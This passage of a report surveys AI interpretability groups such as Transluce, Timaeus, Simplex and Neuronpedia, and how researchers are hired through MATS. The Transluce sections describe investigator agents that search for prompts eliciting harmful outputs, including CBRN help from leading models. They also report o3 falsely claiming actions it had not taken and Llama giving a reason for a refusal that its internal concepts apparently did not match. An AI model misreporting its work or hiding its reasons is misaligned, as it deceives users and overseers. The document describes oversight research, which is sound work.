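People could not easily have guessed these errors from the output. But a single corrected answer is weak evidence for the explanation that comes with it, because Llama may already have been so close to the right answer that almost any disturbance would have corrected it. A stronger test repeats the intervention on many questions and compares the results with those from switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

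Superposition is another difficulty, because switching off one neuron can weaken several concepts at once. Choi and colleagues found "Bible" neurons that were active on texts with no biblical content. They suggested that superposition might be the cause, and that a neuron carrying several concepts could itself cause errors. If so, the description "Bible" is incomplete, and the mistake about 9.11 might come from something else the same neurons respond to.

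### Investigator agents

Transluce's third launch project used investigator agents, which are language models that search for prompts that lead a target model to behave in a specified way. The agents do not need the target's activations, so Transluce could use them on GPT-4o as well as on Llama.

The difficulty is that there are far too many possible prompts to try, and that the most effective ones may be gibberish that no user would type. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat the search as a question about probability. Given that the target produced behaviour y, which prompt x is likely to have come before it? By Bayes' rule:

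p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x)

The first factor is how often the prompt produces the behaviour, and the second is how likely the prompt is as ordinary text. Suppose a natural question has a probability of one in a thousand and produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, while a string of gibberish has a probability of one in a billion but produces a harmful answer 90% of the time. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.00001 for the question and 0.0000000009 for the gibberish, so the investigator should prefer the question by a factor of about 11,000. The question is also the more useful discovery, because real users might ask it.

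Nobody can calculate this for every prompt, so Li and colleagues train a model to produce good prompts directly. The model first learns to take a response and generate a prompt that might have caused it. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that make the target more likely to show the behaviour. A model trained this way tends to keep using one strategy, so a last stage of training pushes it towards prompts that differ from those it has already found.

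Transluce later looked for rare behaviour described only in general terms, such as harmful advice. A second language model judges whether each response fits the description, and the investigator learns from the judge's scores. If the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a batch of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one, and without an example the investigator has nothing to learn from. Transluce therefore developed a method called the propensity bound (PRBO). *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruiting page, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language.

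The group used these methods to search more than 40 million tokens of input and found open-weight models recommending self-harm, getting angry with users and reinforcing their delusions. Transluce also says that small investigator models found ways to make every leading model it tested give forbidden help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

An investigator can prove that a behaviour exists, because anyone can send the prompt and see the result. If the search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have missed the behaviour, so Apollo's original worry about behavioural tests still applies.

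### Docent and the records of agents

By early 2025, AI companies were turning language models into agents that use tools and work through tasks in many steps. Steinhardt pointed out in Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* that the record of one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A benchmark may involve hundreds of attempts, and most developers looked only at the final score.

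Transluce's *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that uses language models to read these records. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent ever cheated, and Docent finds the relevant passages and sorts them into groups. In one of the first tests, Docent showed that GPT-4o was failing some tasks on a computer security benchmark because the test environment lacked software that the agent tried to use. Installing the missing software raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had understated its ability. Docent also found that GPT-4o began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing one task.

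Counting a behaviour requires a definition of it, and Schwettmann says in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy. Docent helps a user turn a rough idea into a rubric, which is a set of detailed instructions that a language model can follow to judge each record. The user looks at borderline cases, decides which count, and adjusts the rubric. The final count depends on the user's decisions and on how reliably the model applies the rubric, so checking some cases by hand is worthwhile.

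Transluce used the same approach on OpenAI's o3 model before its release in 2025, and found that o3 persistently claimed to have taken actions for users that it had not taken. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists this investigation as an example of Docent's use.

According to a Transluce fundraising appeal, more than 25 organizations had used Docent by about the end of 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo and the evaluation nonprofit METR. Docent was also used in the safety analysis of Claude 4 before its release. Transluce was still developing the tool in June 2026, when its *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) described a framework for making such analyses easier to verify. By then, Docent was available in a public test version.

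### Predictive concept decoders

Transluce returned to studying the internals of models in December 2025 with a method that trains one AI system to explain another. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that reduces the activations of the model under study to a short list of concepts. A decoder, also a language model, then uses the list to answer questions about what that model will do.

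The encoder works much like the first half of an SAE. For an activation a, it computes

a′ = W_emb × TopK(W_enc × a + b)

W_enc gives each concept a score, TopK keeps the k highest and sets the others to zero, and W_emb turns the result into numbers the decoder can take as input. The model studied in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder had 32,768 concepts and kept 16 for each token, while Llama's own activation for a token has 4,096 numbers.

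The design deliberately separates the encoder from the decoder. The decoder never sees the original activations, so everything it learns about them must pass through the short list. The encoder never sees the question, so it can't tailor the list to one answer and has to find concepts that are useful for many. A person can also inspect the list to see what an answer was based on. Steinhardt's *Scalable end-to-end interpretability* argues that sparse features are valuable mainly because people can inspect them this way, not because they solve superposition.

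Huang and colleagues need a large amount of training data and get it from ordinary web pages. They cut a passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two, and the encoder reads Llama's activations on the second. The decoder must then predict the third piece, s, one token at a time. Training lowers this loss:

L = −Σ log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, concepts)

In the three-neuron example, a French contract has the activation (2, 0, 0). An encoder with k = 2 would score the four patterns and keep French and legal. Suppose the next word is *contrat*. A decoder that receives both concepts might give this word a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.6. If it received only the legal concept, the probability might be 1% and the loss 4.6. Training therefore favours an encoder that passes on both.

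Like Apollo's output-trained SAEs, the method ignores patterns in an activation that do not help with prediction. But its decoder learns to predict the actual text of the web page, which may differ from what Llama would have predicted. The method can therefore pick out a concept because it helps the decoder, even if Llama does not use it. Ordinary probes have the same limitation. Huang and colleagues tried training on Llama's predictions instead and got slightly worse results.

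After this stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to answer questions about the attributes Llama assumed a user had, such as a job or marital status. They used 78 attributes for training and kept two, gender and age, for the test. In one test case, a hidden instruction told Llama that the user was a woman, and the user then asked about brain fog. The decoder received only the concepts from the user's message and had to say which gender Llama was assuming.

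After training on at least 36 million tokens, the decoders did about as well on these questions as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the full activations. So the short list reduced accuracy only slightly here, though it hurt performance on some harder tasks. When the researchers replaced the encoder with an SAE they had trained separately, the results were poor, so training the two parts together matters.

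Huang and colleagues say the concepts became easier to interpret with more training data, but the improvement levelled off after about 100 million tokens. SAEs that kept 50 features per token did worse than the concept decoders with little data but better with more. SAEs trained with Apollo's loss levelled off in the same way. The researchers suspect that predicting the output is too easy a task to keep improving the concepts. Many concepts also fell out of use during training, nearly a third in one long run, until the researchers added a second loss to revive them.

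The lists also don't always explain an answer in a way that a person would recognise. In one case where Llama assumed that the user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader can guess why they helped, but would be unlikely to infer "male user" from those two labels alone.

The most interesting results concern things that a model does not report about itself. The decoders detected when a prompt was a jailbreak and when Llama had used a secret hint, which asking Llama directly did not reveal. In another case, Llama refused a harmful request and gave protecting the user as its reason, but the decoder gave legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Liability might be the real reason, but text about dangerous requests often mentions it, so the concepts could be active without influencing the decision. A better test would be to suppress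 them and check whether Llama still refuses. Huang and colleagues call such uses of the decoders speculative.

### How far Transluce moved from internals to behaviour

*Wired* described Transluce as a nonprofit interpretability startup, according to MIT News' *In the Media*. That description no longer fits very well. By November 2026, Transluce's *Governance* page grouped its research under three headings: incident investigations, evaluations and training models for oversight. Interpretability was not one of them, although concept decoders would fit under the third. Docent was the only product listed. Transluce had also founded the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators.

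The founders did not start with interpretability alone and then abandon it, since investigator agents were already there at the launch. Steinhardt presents all of the work as one programme, which asks three questions about three kinds of data:

| | What happened? | What could have happened? | Why did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Docent | Investigator agents | Changing parts of a prompt to see what matters |
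| Internals | Neuron descriptions | Finding inputs that activate a chosen feature | Predictive concept decoders |
| Training data | Searching the data for relevant examples | Finding training sets that cause a behaviour | Tracing a behaviour back to its training data |

He argues that progress in one part of the table helps with the others. For instance, descriptions of neurons make the cause of an answer easier to find, and an investigator finds more behaviour to explain. The founding letter describes one way to combine the parts, which is to search for prompts that activate features related to deception while the model's output shows no sign of it.

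This explains why Transluce does both kinds of work, but not why the balance shifted. One reason is probably that Monitor needs a model's weights, so it could not be used on o3 or Claude, while Docent needs only a record of what an agent did. Another is likely that companies and evaluators had many agent records they could not read, so Docent was immediately useful to them. The neuron descriptions had been downloaded more than 12,000 times by about the end of 2025, but Transluce could point to far more practical uses of Docent.

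Governments, too, mostly want to know what a model will do. Transluce has worked as a contractor to the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. In its fundraising appeal, Transluce cites this work as an example of technical help with independent evaluations but gives no findings. Incident investigations also tend to focus on behavior, because investigators are more likely to have a record of a system's actions than of its activations.

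In the appeal, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year and said that about 20% of its funding was earned. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, none of its 2025 revenue came directly from AI developers, so the earned income must have come from other customers. Employees of AI developers donated 38% of the 2025 revenue. Transluce planned to spend 60% of the new money on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing, and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent risks.

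Transluce also told donors that one way it could fail was by building good tools that people use but that "do not fundamentally change the way we understand AI systems". Docent is already a good tool that people use. Changing how we understand AI systems depends more on work like the concept decoders, whose published results so far come mainly from one model with 8 billion parameters.

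## Smaller groups and companies founded between 2023 and 2025

Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce all raised millions of dollars within about a year of starting. Other interpretability organizations founded in the same period were smaller, and most had a narrower focus. Leap Labs and Guide Labs were companies that expected regulators and cautious businesses to want models they could inspect. Timaeus and Simplex were research groups that applied theory from mathematics and physics. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up and test features that others have found.

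### Leap Labs and the demand for audits

In 2023 Leap Labs announced that it was building a "universal interpretability engine". A customer would put in a model, ideally with its training data, and get back a readable explanation of what the model had learned. The company wanted methods that work on any type of model and give the same answer regardless of the random seed. Sparse autoencoders don't meet the second requirement, because their feature lists change when researchers retrain them.

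Leap Labs was a for-profit company incorporated in the US, and it asked for "funding/investment", a request open to both donors and investors. It offered donors more paid jobs for alignment researchers and public demonstrations of how fragile powerful models are, and it offered investors a company that planned to grow quickly in a market that regulation was about to create. Leap Labs predicted that governments and companies would begin to audit powerful models, at least for bias, and it wanted those audits to use its methods.

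Demand for outside examination of AI models did come, but mostly for examining their behaviour rather than their internals. Governments and AI companies paid Apollo mainly for behavioural testing, and Transluce's one product analyses records of what agents did. Behavioural evidence is easier for buyers to use. An auditor can check whether a model gives dangerous advice by asking it for some, but there is no agreed way to turn a list of features found inside a model into a pass or a fail.

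There is no clear evidence that regulation created a market for audits of models' internals, or that Leap Labs sold any. It is also unclear what became of the company. Its announcement called scientific discovery "an important side quest", but discovery may have had better commercial prospects than audits, since most of the partners Goodfire announced after Rakuten worked in science.

### Guide Labs and models that explain themselves

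Guide Labs also expected regulation to increase demand, but it wanted to sell new models instead of explanations of existing ones. Julius Adebayo, its chief executive, co-founded the company in San Francisco. The directory entry *Guide Labs* gives the founding year as 2022, but Extruct AI's *Guide Labs Analysis* gives 2023. The company went through the startup programme Y Combinator in early 2024. That November it raised $9.3 million in a seed round led by Initialized Capital, more than Goodfire raised in its seed round.

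In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024), Adebayo argues that researchers who reverse-engineer finished models have produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. He wants to design models so that the explanation is part of how they work. Guide Labs' launch post lists medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields in which experts need to know why a model gave an answer. The company promised to show them which understandable factors and which parts of the prompt influenced an output, and which training data led to it.

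The simplest design of this kind is a concept bottleneck, in which the model has to turn its activations into scores for a list of named concepts, and its later layers receive only those scores. Suppose the list in the three-neuron example contains French and legal terms but not dates. Anyone can then see that the model treated a text as a French contract, and can change the result by changing a score. But the later layers don't receive the information that the text contains a date, so they predict the next word less accurately.

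A designer can recover the lost accuracy by adding concepts, which someone must think of or a method must discover. Passing the rest of the activation through a second, unlabeled channel also restores accuracy, but whatever passes through it is as hard to interpret as before. Guide Labs would face the same choice even if it did not use this exact design.

It is hard to say how much accuracy Guide Labs' models lose. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*, an article on the seed round, describes PRISM, a family of models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters that show which patterns in the training data influenced each prediction. It repeats the claim that they do this with "minimal performance or training overhead", which does not quantify the loss. FAR.AI's codebook models are a reason for caution, because their loss of accuracy also looked modest until a comparison showed that an ordinary model less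 than half their size did equally well. A customer could use the same comparison to judge how much performance PRISM loses.

Guide Labs has since released a large language model. MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report that every token the model produces can be traced to its origins in the training data. This would help a bank that has to justify a decision. It is less useful for finding deception, because knowing which texts influenced a word does not reveal what the model computed to produce it.

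Guide Labs' larger problem is persuading customers to switch to its own model, whereas Goodfire can study whichever open-weight model they already use. Guide Labs has about eight employees, according to the directory that dates the company to 2022, and must compete with developers that have far more people and computing power. If customers keep an ordinary model because it is more capable, they won't benefit from the explanations that Guide Labs' model provides.

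### Timaeus and the formation of structure

Timaeus studied how networks change during training. Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced it on 22 October 2023 in *Announcing Timaeus*. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had established the research agenda. The group had a $142,000 grant through Manifund, and Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor. Evan Hubinger, who had also helped fund Apollo, was one of the main donors and an adviser.

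Its founders called their approach developmental interpretability. They suspected that the important structures in a network form in phase transitions, which are fairly abrupt changes in what the network computes. If so, researchers could watch for these transitions during training and perhaps intervene before a dangerous ability or goal developed. Most methods in this report start with a finished model, when such an ability or goal may already have developed.

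Timaeus looks for transitions using singular learning theory, a theory founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Its main tool is the local learning coefficient (λ), which measures how complex a solution is.

Suppose training has arrived at a set of weights, w\*, with loss L(w\*). Some nearby sets of weights have almost the same loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. The coefficient measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the permitted error ε gets smaller:

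λ = lim log V(ε) / log ε, as ε → 0

With a single weight, V is just the width of an interval. Here are two cases where the best value is w = 0:

| Loss | Width at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

The second valley has a flatter bottom, so more values of w remain acceptable as the standard gets stricter, and λ is lower. For an ordinary bowl-shaped valley in d weights, λ is d/2. Each weight that doesn't affect the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so a valley in four weights has a λ of 2, or 1.5 if one of them is irrelevant. λ is therefore roughly half the number of weights that a solution depends on. Researchers estimate it in larger networks by moving the weights at random near w\* and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

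The coefficient is useful because it helps predict which of two solutions a learner will prefer. In singular learning theory, an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, favours the region with the lower value of

F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples. The first term punishes inaccuracy and the second punishes complexity. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, and a more complex one with a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 5:

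| Examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 84.5 |

The learner selects the simple solution with 100 examples and the complex one with 1,000. This change, a Bayesian phase transition, happens at about 350 examples because the accuracy term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the complexity term grows only with log n.

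Murfet's group looked for such transitions in the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. In the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus*, a member of the group cited work with Chen and colleagues that had estimated and compared the coefficients of competing arrangements of features in this model. The comparison gave evidence that Bayesian transitions separate the network's solutions. The network was very small, and the same researcher said that nobody had yet established such transitions in larger networks.

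One commenter doubted that the term "phase transition" fitted the evidence. Researchers often use it when the loss falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but several parts of a network learning at once can produce that curve too. The theory also differs from practice, because it describes a learner that considers all possible sets of weights, while ordinary training adjusts one set step by step. Timaeus's researchers think transitions in the theory and in training are related, because the same special points of the loss control both, but they accept that the link is not obvious.

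Timaeus thought the strongest criticism of its approach was that nobody knew how common transitions are or whether they are a good target for alignment. There might be a few large, obvious transitions and some very small ones that would take a lot of computing to find, with none in between. If everything that matters for safety happened in the small ones, the approach would not help much.

According to Timaeus's first progress report, it was unclear when the group began whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at a large enough scale, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. By 2026 its leaders claimed practical applications in billion-parameter models, but they had also decided that Timaeus was too small. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus's researchers had joined staff of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team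 to form a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. The founding team included Hoogland, van Wingerden and Murfet, who had given up a tenured post.

Resolution argued that no theoretical alignment nonprofit had yet changed how developers train their largest models, and that doing so would take more engineering than small groups could manage. It also acknowledged a limit of the Timaeus approach, which is that learning theory might identify when in training an intervention has most effect but cannot specify what behaviour to aim for. The institute's researchers worked on specifying that behaviour.

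Coefficient Giving then gave the new organization $160 million, of which $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The full grant is over 1,100 times the size of Timaeus's first. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* says that Resolution has merged with Timaeus and has nearly 30 staff. Timaeus no longer seems to exist as a separate organization, and its research is now one part of a broader programme that relies heavily on automating alignment research.

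### Simplex and the geometry of belief

Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex in 2024. They wanted to predict what a network's activations should look like before examining them, a prediction that sparse autoencoders don't provide.

Their theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. The process has three hidden states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after the digit that comes next. An observer sees only the digits and has to work out the current state.

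At first each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, it came either from One, which always produces a 1 and then moves to Random, or from Random, which produces a 1 half the time and then moves to Zero. One is twice as likely to be the source, so the observer now assigns a probability of 2/3 to Random and 1/3 to Zero. If the next digit is also 1, the process must have been in Random, because Zero never produces a 1, and it must now be in Zero.

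The general rule for updating a belief η after seeing a token x is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, produces x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the bottom of the fraction adds up the entries on top and makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Applying the rule gives these beliefs:

| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
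|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that only had to predict that digit could treat the two cases as the same. But if the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to represent the two beliefs differently, even while they lead to the same immediate prediction.

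Each belief is three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Simplex predicts that a network trained on the process will contain a copy of this picture. To look for it, the researchers calculate the correct belief, b, for every input, record the network's activation, a, and fit the best linear map between them:

b ≈ Wa + c

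This is a kind of probe, but its labels come from a theory instead of from a person's judgement about what a text contains.

In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on another process with three hidden states, called Mess3. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal in the triangle, an infinitely detailed pattern that would be hard to produce by accident. The network's last layer had 64 numbers for each token, and the researchers found a two-dimensional slice of it with nearly the same fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone had not created the fractal.

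Mess3's beliefs are closely related to its next-token predictions, so the researchers may have found only that the network stores the prediction it is about to make. To address this, they used a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations fitted the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This result is less visually striking than the fractal, but it is better evidence for the theory. However, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

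Shai and colleagues showed that a linear map can recover the network's beliefs from its activations, but not how the network updates them. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three possible tokens, while language models use more than 50,000. The method's main attraction was that researchers could calculate the correct answer in advance, which they can't do for ordinary text because nobody knows its hidden states. Ordinary text would also have far more possible states than any model's activations have dimensions, so a language model would have to compress its representation of them somehow.

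Simplex later reported one way a network could do this. When a process consists of independent parts, transformers learn to represent a separate belief about each part. With ten independent parts of three states each, a complete belief takes 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs take 20. How well this works for language depends on how neatly the subject matter of ordinary text divides into independent parts.

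The founders started with little money. In a 2024 funding proposal, they reported a first donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in early commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They wanted to hire four people for a year and proposed, among other things, to test sparse autoencoders on networks whose correct internal geometry they already knew.

Simplex solved its funding problem by joining the Astera Institute, which has an endowment of more than $3 billion. In August 2025, Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, still called Simplex an Astera grantee, but by March 2026 it was hiring as a research team at Astera. Simplex describes itself as a nonprofit on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether it remains a separate legal entity. Astera's *AI Safety* describes Simplex as the institute's largest effort to make AI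 safer by understanding intelligence, and says it is now applying its methods to leading models. The most serious doubt about Simplex's work is whether its methods will succeed on those models.

### Neuronpedia and shared tools

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia, a website that is useful even to researchers who disagree about theory. It began as a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. According to the site's own history, the game collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But it served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed the game on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom and turned the site into a tool for studying sparse autoencoders.

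Neuronpedia provides software for examining the thousands of unlabelled features that a researcher gets from training an autoencoder, so that researchers don't have to build their own. It gives each feature a page, called a dashboard, that shows the texts on which the feature is most active, the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and how often it is active. Visitors can test a feature on new text or use it to steer a model. They can also search over 50 million features and other directions, by description or by entering a text to see which ones respond. Each dashboard has its own address, so someone who reads a claim about a feature can check it without downloading the model.

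Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges formed Decode Research, which builds and operates Neuronpedia. Its exact founding date is unclear, but the site's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) named it as the operator in January 2025. Like Timaeus, Decode used Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. It also maintains SAELens, a free library for training sparse autoencoders. Researchers can train an autoencoder with SAELens and then publish its features on Neuronpedia.

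Donors, rather than users, fund most of this work. Lin named Manifund as the first donor. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, then paid for a year of work, and Open Philanthropy also supported it. The work can be expensive because every feature needs its own computation. Bloom's first autoencoders produced about 295,000 dashboards. Decode Research planned 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for Google's open-weight Gemma models. When it asked donors on Manifund to cover the computing costs, it had made about 20% of the dashboards and expected to keep none of the money.

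This is a sensible use of donations, since each research group would otherwise have to build much the same software. It also makes a lot of other people's work depend on a small team, although anyone can freely copy the code and data. Neuronpedia was also vulnerable because it had committed to sparse autoencoders about a year before Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave them a lower priority. Lin's team responded by adding other methods. By 2026 the site offered a circuit tracer, which follows how features affect one another inside a model, and tools that describe activations in ordinary language. In May it published one such tool for Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose features Goodfire had stopped offering through its public service three months earlier.

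## How newcomers were hired and careers changed

Free tools such as SAELens and Neuronpedia let people practise interpretability before they were paid to do it. A common next step was a short training programme in which an established researcher supervised the newcomer on a project. The best documented is MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships of about three months in AI safety research. MATS says its alumni include co-founders of Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs.

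### From self-study to a job

When Apollo Research recruited for its interpretability team in 2023, the team kept its new method secret, but Apollo expected most of the daily work to resemble published projects, such as those on toy models of superposition. Self-taught applicants could therefore practise much the same kind of work by reproducing those projects at home or on a course.

Applicants for an interpretability job advertised on the site Apply4U could have experience from academic research, or from independent work under a personal grant or in MATS, ARENA (a course in machine learning for safety research) or AI Safety Camp (which forms teams of newcomers around a project). Experience was not strictly necessary, and even small unpublished projects helped, because they showed how an applicant approached interpretability.

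MATS offers fellows a mentor, money and contacts. Its summer 2026 fellows received $15,000 for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager. Some fellows continue their projects in an extension after the main programme. During the spring 2024 extension, MATS took its London fellows to DeepMind, where they could discuss their work with safety researchers. Apollo was among the organizations that gave talks at the London fellows' shared office. Other fellows worked at FAR Labs, FAR.AI's shared office in Berkeley, and could attend events there. So fellows often met possible employers well before they applied for a job.

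Publishing the project made it visible to people who had never met its author. When Tristan Hume decided to help fund Apollo Research, he wrote in a comment on its funding application that earlier research by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Sharkey's contribution was an interim report, published on an online forum rather than in a journal. Cunningham and colleagues, whose affiliations included both MATS and Apollo, published a paper on sparse autoencoders in 2023, another example of how closely training and research overlapped.

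### How MATS chooses its fellows

About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications, and about 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

For experimental research, MATS used this formula:

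score = 0.50 R + 0.35 T + 0.15 S

T = 0.50 M + 0.30 E + 0.20 A

R stands for research skills, T for technical ability and S for soft skills. Technical ability combines machine learning engineering (M), software engineering (E) and mathematics (A). MATS multiplied R by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

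Suppose an experienced programmer scores 95 out of 100 for software engineering, 60 for machine learning, 60 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. Her research score is 50, but her research was in an unrelated field, so MATS reduces it to 30. Her technical score is 70.5, and her total is 50.2. If the same research had been in interpretability, her total would be 60.2. A perfect software score would add only about half a point to her total.

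The formula therefore favours people who have already done relevant research, whether in a doctorate or in their spare time, so MATS is a route into the field mainly for newcomers with some research experience.

### What the alumni surveys show

MATS reported in its call for applications to the ninth cohort that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded an active startup in the field. The next call gave about the same percentages for alumni in general. Both figures include people at AI companies and in government, and neither shows how many work on interpretability.

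MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 responses and analysed 106 of them. The analysis does not include a response rate, but MATS had trained a little over 450 people by about that time. If it surveyed all of them, about 27% responded.

With a response rate that low, the true share is very uncertain. Suppose that 80% of the 123 respondents, or 98 people, work in AI safety. The share among all alumni could then be anywhere from 22%, if none of the other 327 do, to 94%, if all of them do. It is presumably well inside this range, but alumni with good news are more likely to answer, and MATS acknowledges a strong bias of this kind.

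The survey's employment figures also contradict one another, and none is reliable enough to quote as an employment rate. MATS's summary says that between 50% and more than 80% of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort, while its table gives 83% to 100%. For the most recent cohort, the table lists 94% at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Some jobs could fit both descriptions, but it is hard to believe that every respondent from a cohort of newcomers had joined a leading AI company.

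The answers about publications and funding are more believable. Adding up MATS's figures for neighbouring cohorts gives:

| Cohorts | Respondents | Published since MATS | Received funding since MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 20 | 85% | 90% |
| 6 | 23 | 74% | 65% |
| 7 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 36% | 21% |

Recent cohorts had less time to publish or win a grant, and MATS counted missing answers as "no", so their results don't mean that the fellows got worse.

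Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most. The other three answers together received 75 mentions, so employers may have valued the programme as much for vouching for people as for teaching them.

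A survey of fellows would not show how much MATS changed their careers, even if every fellow answered, because the programme accepts only about one applicant in 18 and many of those it picks might have found safety jobs anyway. A better test would compare the last few people each mentor accepted with the first few on the waiting list, since the two groups should be nearly equally promising. MATS treats the survey results as an upper limit on its effect.

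### Where the early staff came from

Public biographies describe the earlier work of 11 early staff members at Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. "Early" staff here means the eight people Apollo announced at its launch, Goodfire's founders and founding team, and Transluce's founders and the researchers who had joined by early 2025. One person can appear in several columns below. "AI company" includes Conjecture, the London startup where Sharkey worked before Apollo.

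| | People with a known background | Short programme | Doctoral study | AI company | Other software or startup work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 3 of 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Goodfire | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Transluce | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At Apollo, the three are Hobbhahn, Sharkey and Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, who had spent over 15 years helping startups grow.

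Of Goodfire's three founders, McGrath had a doctorate and had worked at DeepMind. Ho and Balsam came from Ho's recruiting startup, where Balsam led the machine learning and core platform teams, as Deng reported. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, had been a software engineer and technical lead at the investment firm Two Sigma, according to The Org's *Myra Deng*. She was also taking a master's degree at Stanford.

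Transluce's Steinhardt has a doctorate from Stanford and worked at OpenAI, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025), a biography from an AI conference in Singapore. Schwettmann studied brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, where she earned her doctorate, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Neil Chowdhury*. Daniel Johnson came from Google Research and is also affiliated with the University of Toronto. *Daniel D. Johnson*, an entry in a database of computer scientists, does not specify whether he studied for a doctorate there, so the table omits this.

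The count of one for short programmes is almost certainly too low. The one person counted is Hobbhahn, and even his biography on the MATS website, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists his doctorate and a job in AI forecasting but not his time as a MATS fellow. His fellowship is on record because his mentor, Evan Hubinger, declared it as a conflict of interest when funding Apollo. Other people may also have left a three-month programme off their biographies. The count also leans towards founders and senior staff, because they are the most likely to have published biographies, and these people are the least likely to have needed a training programme.

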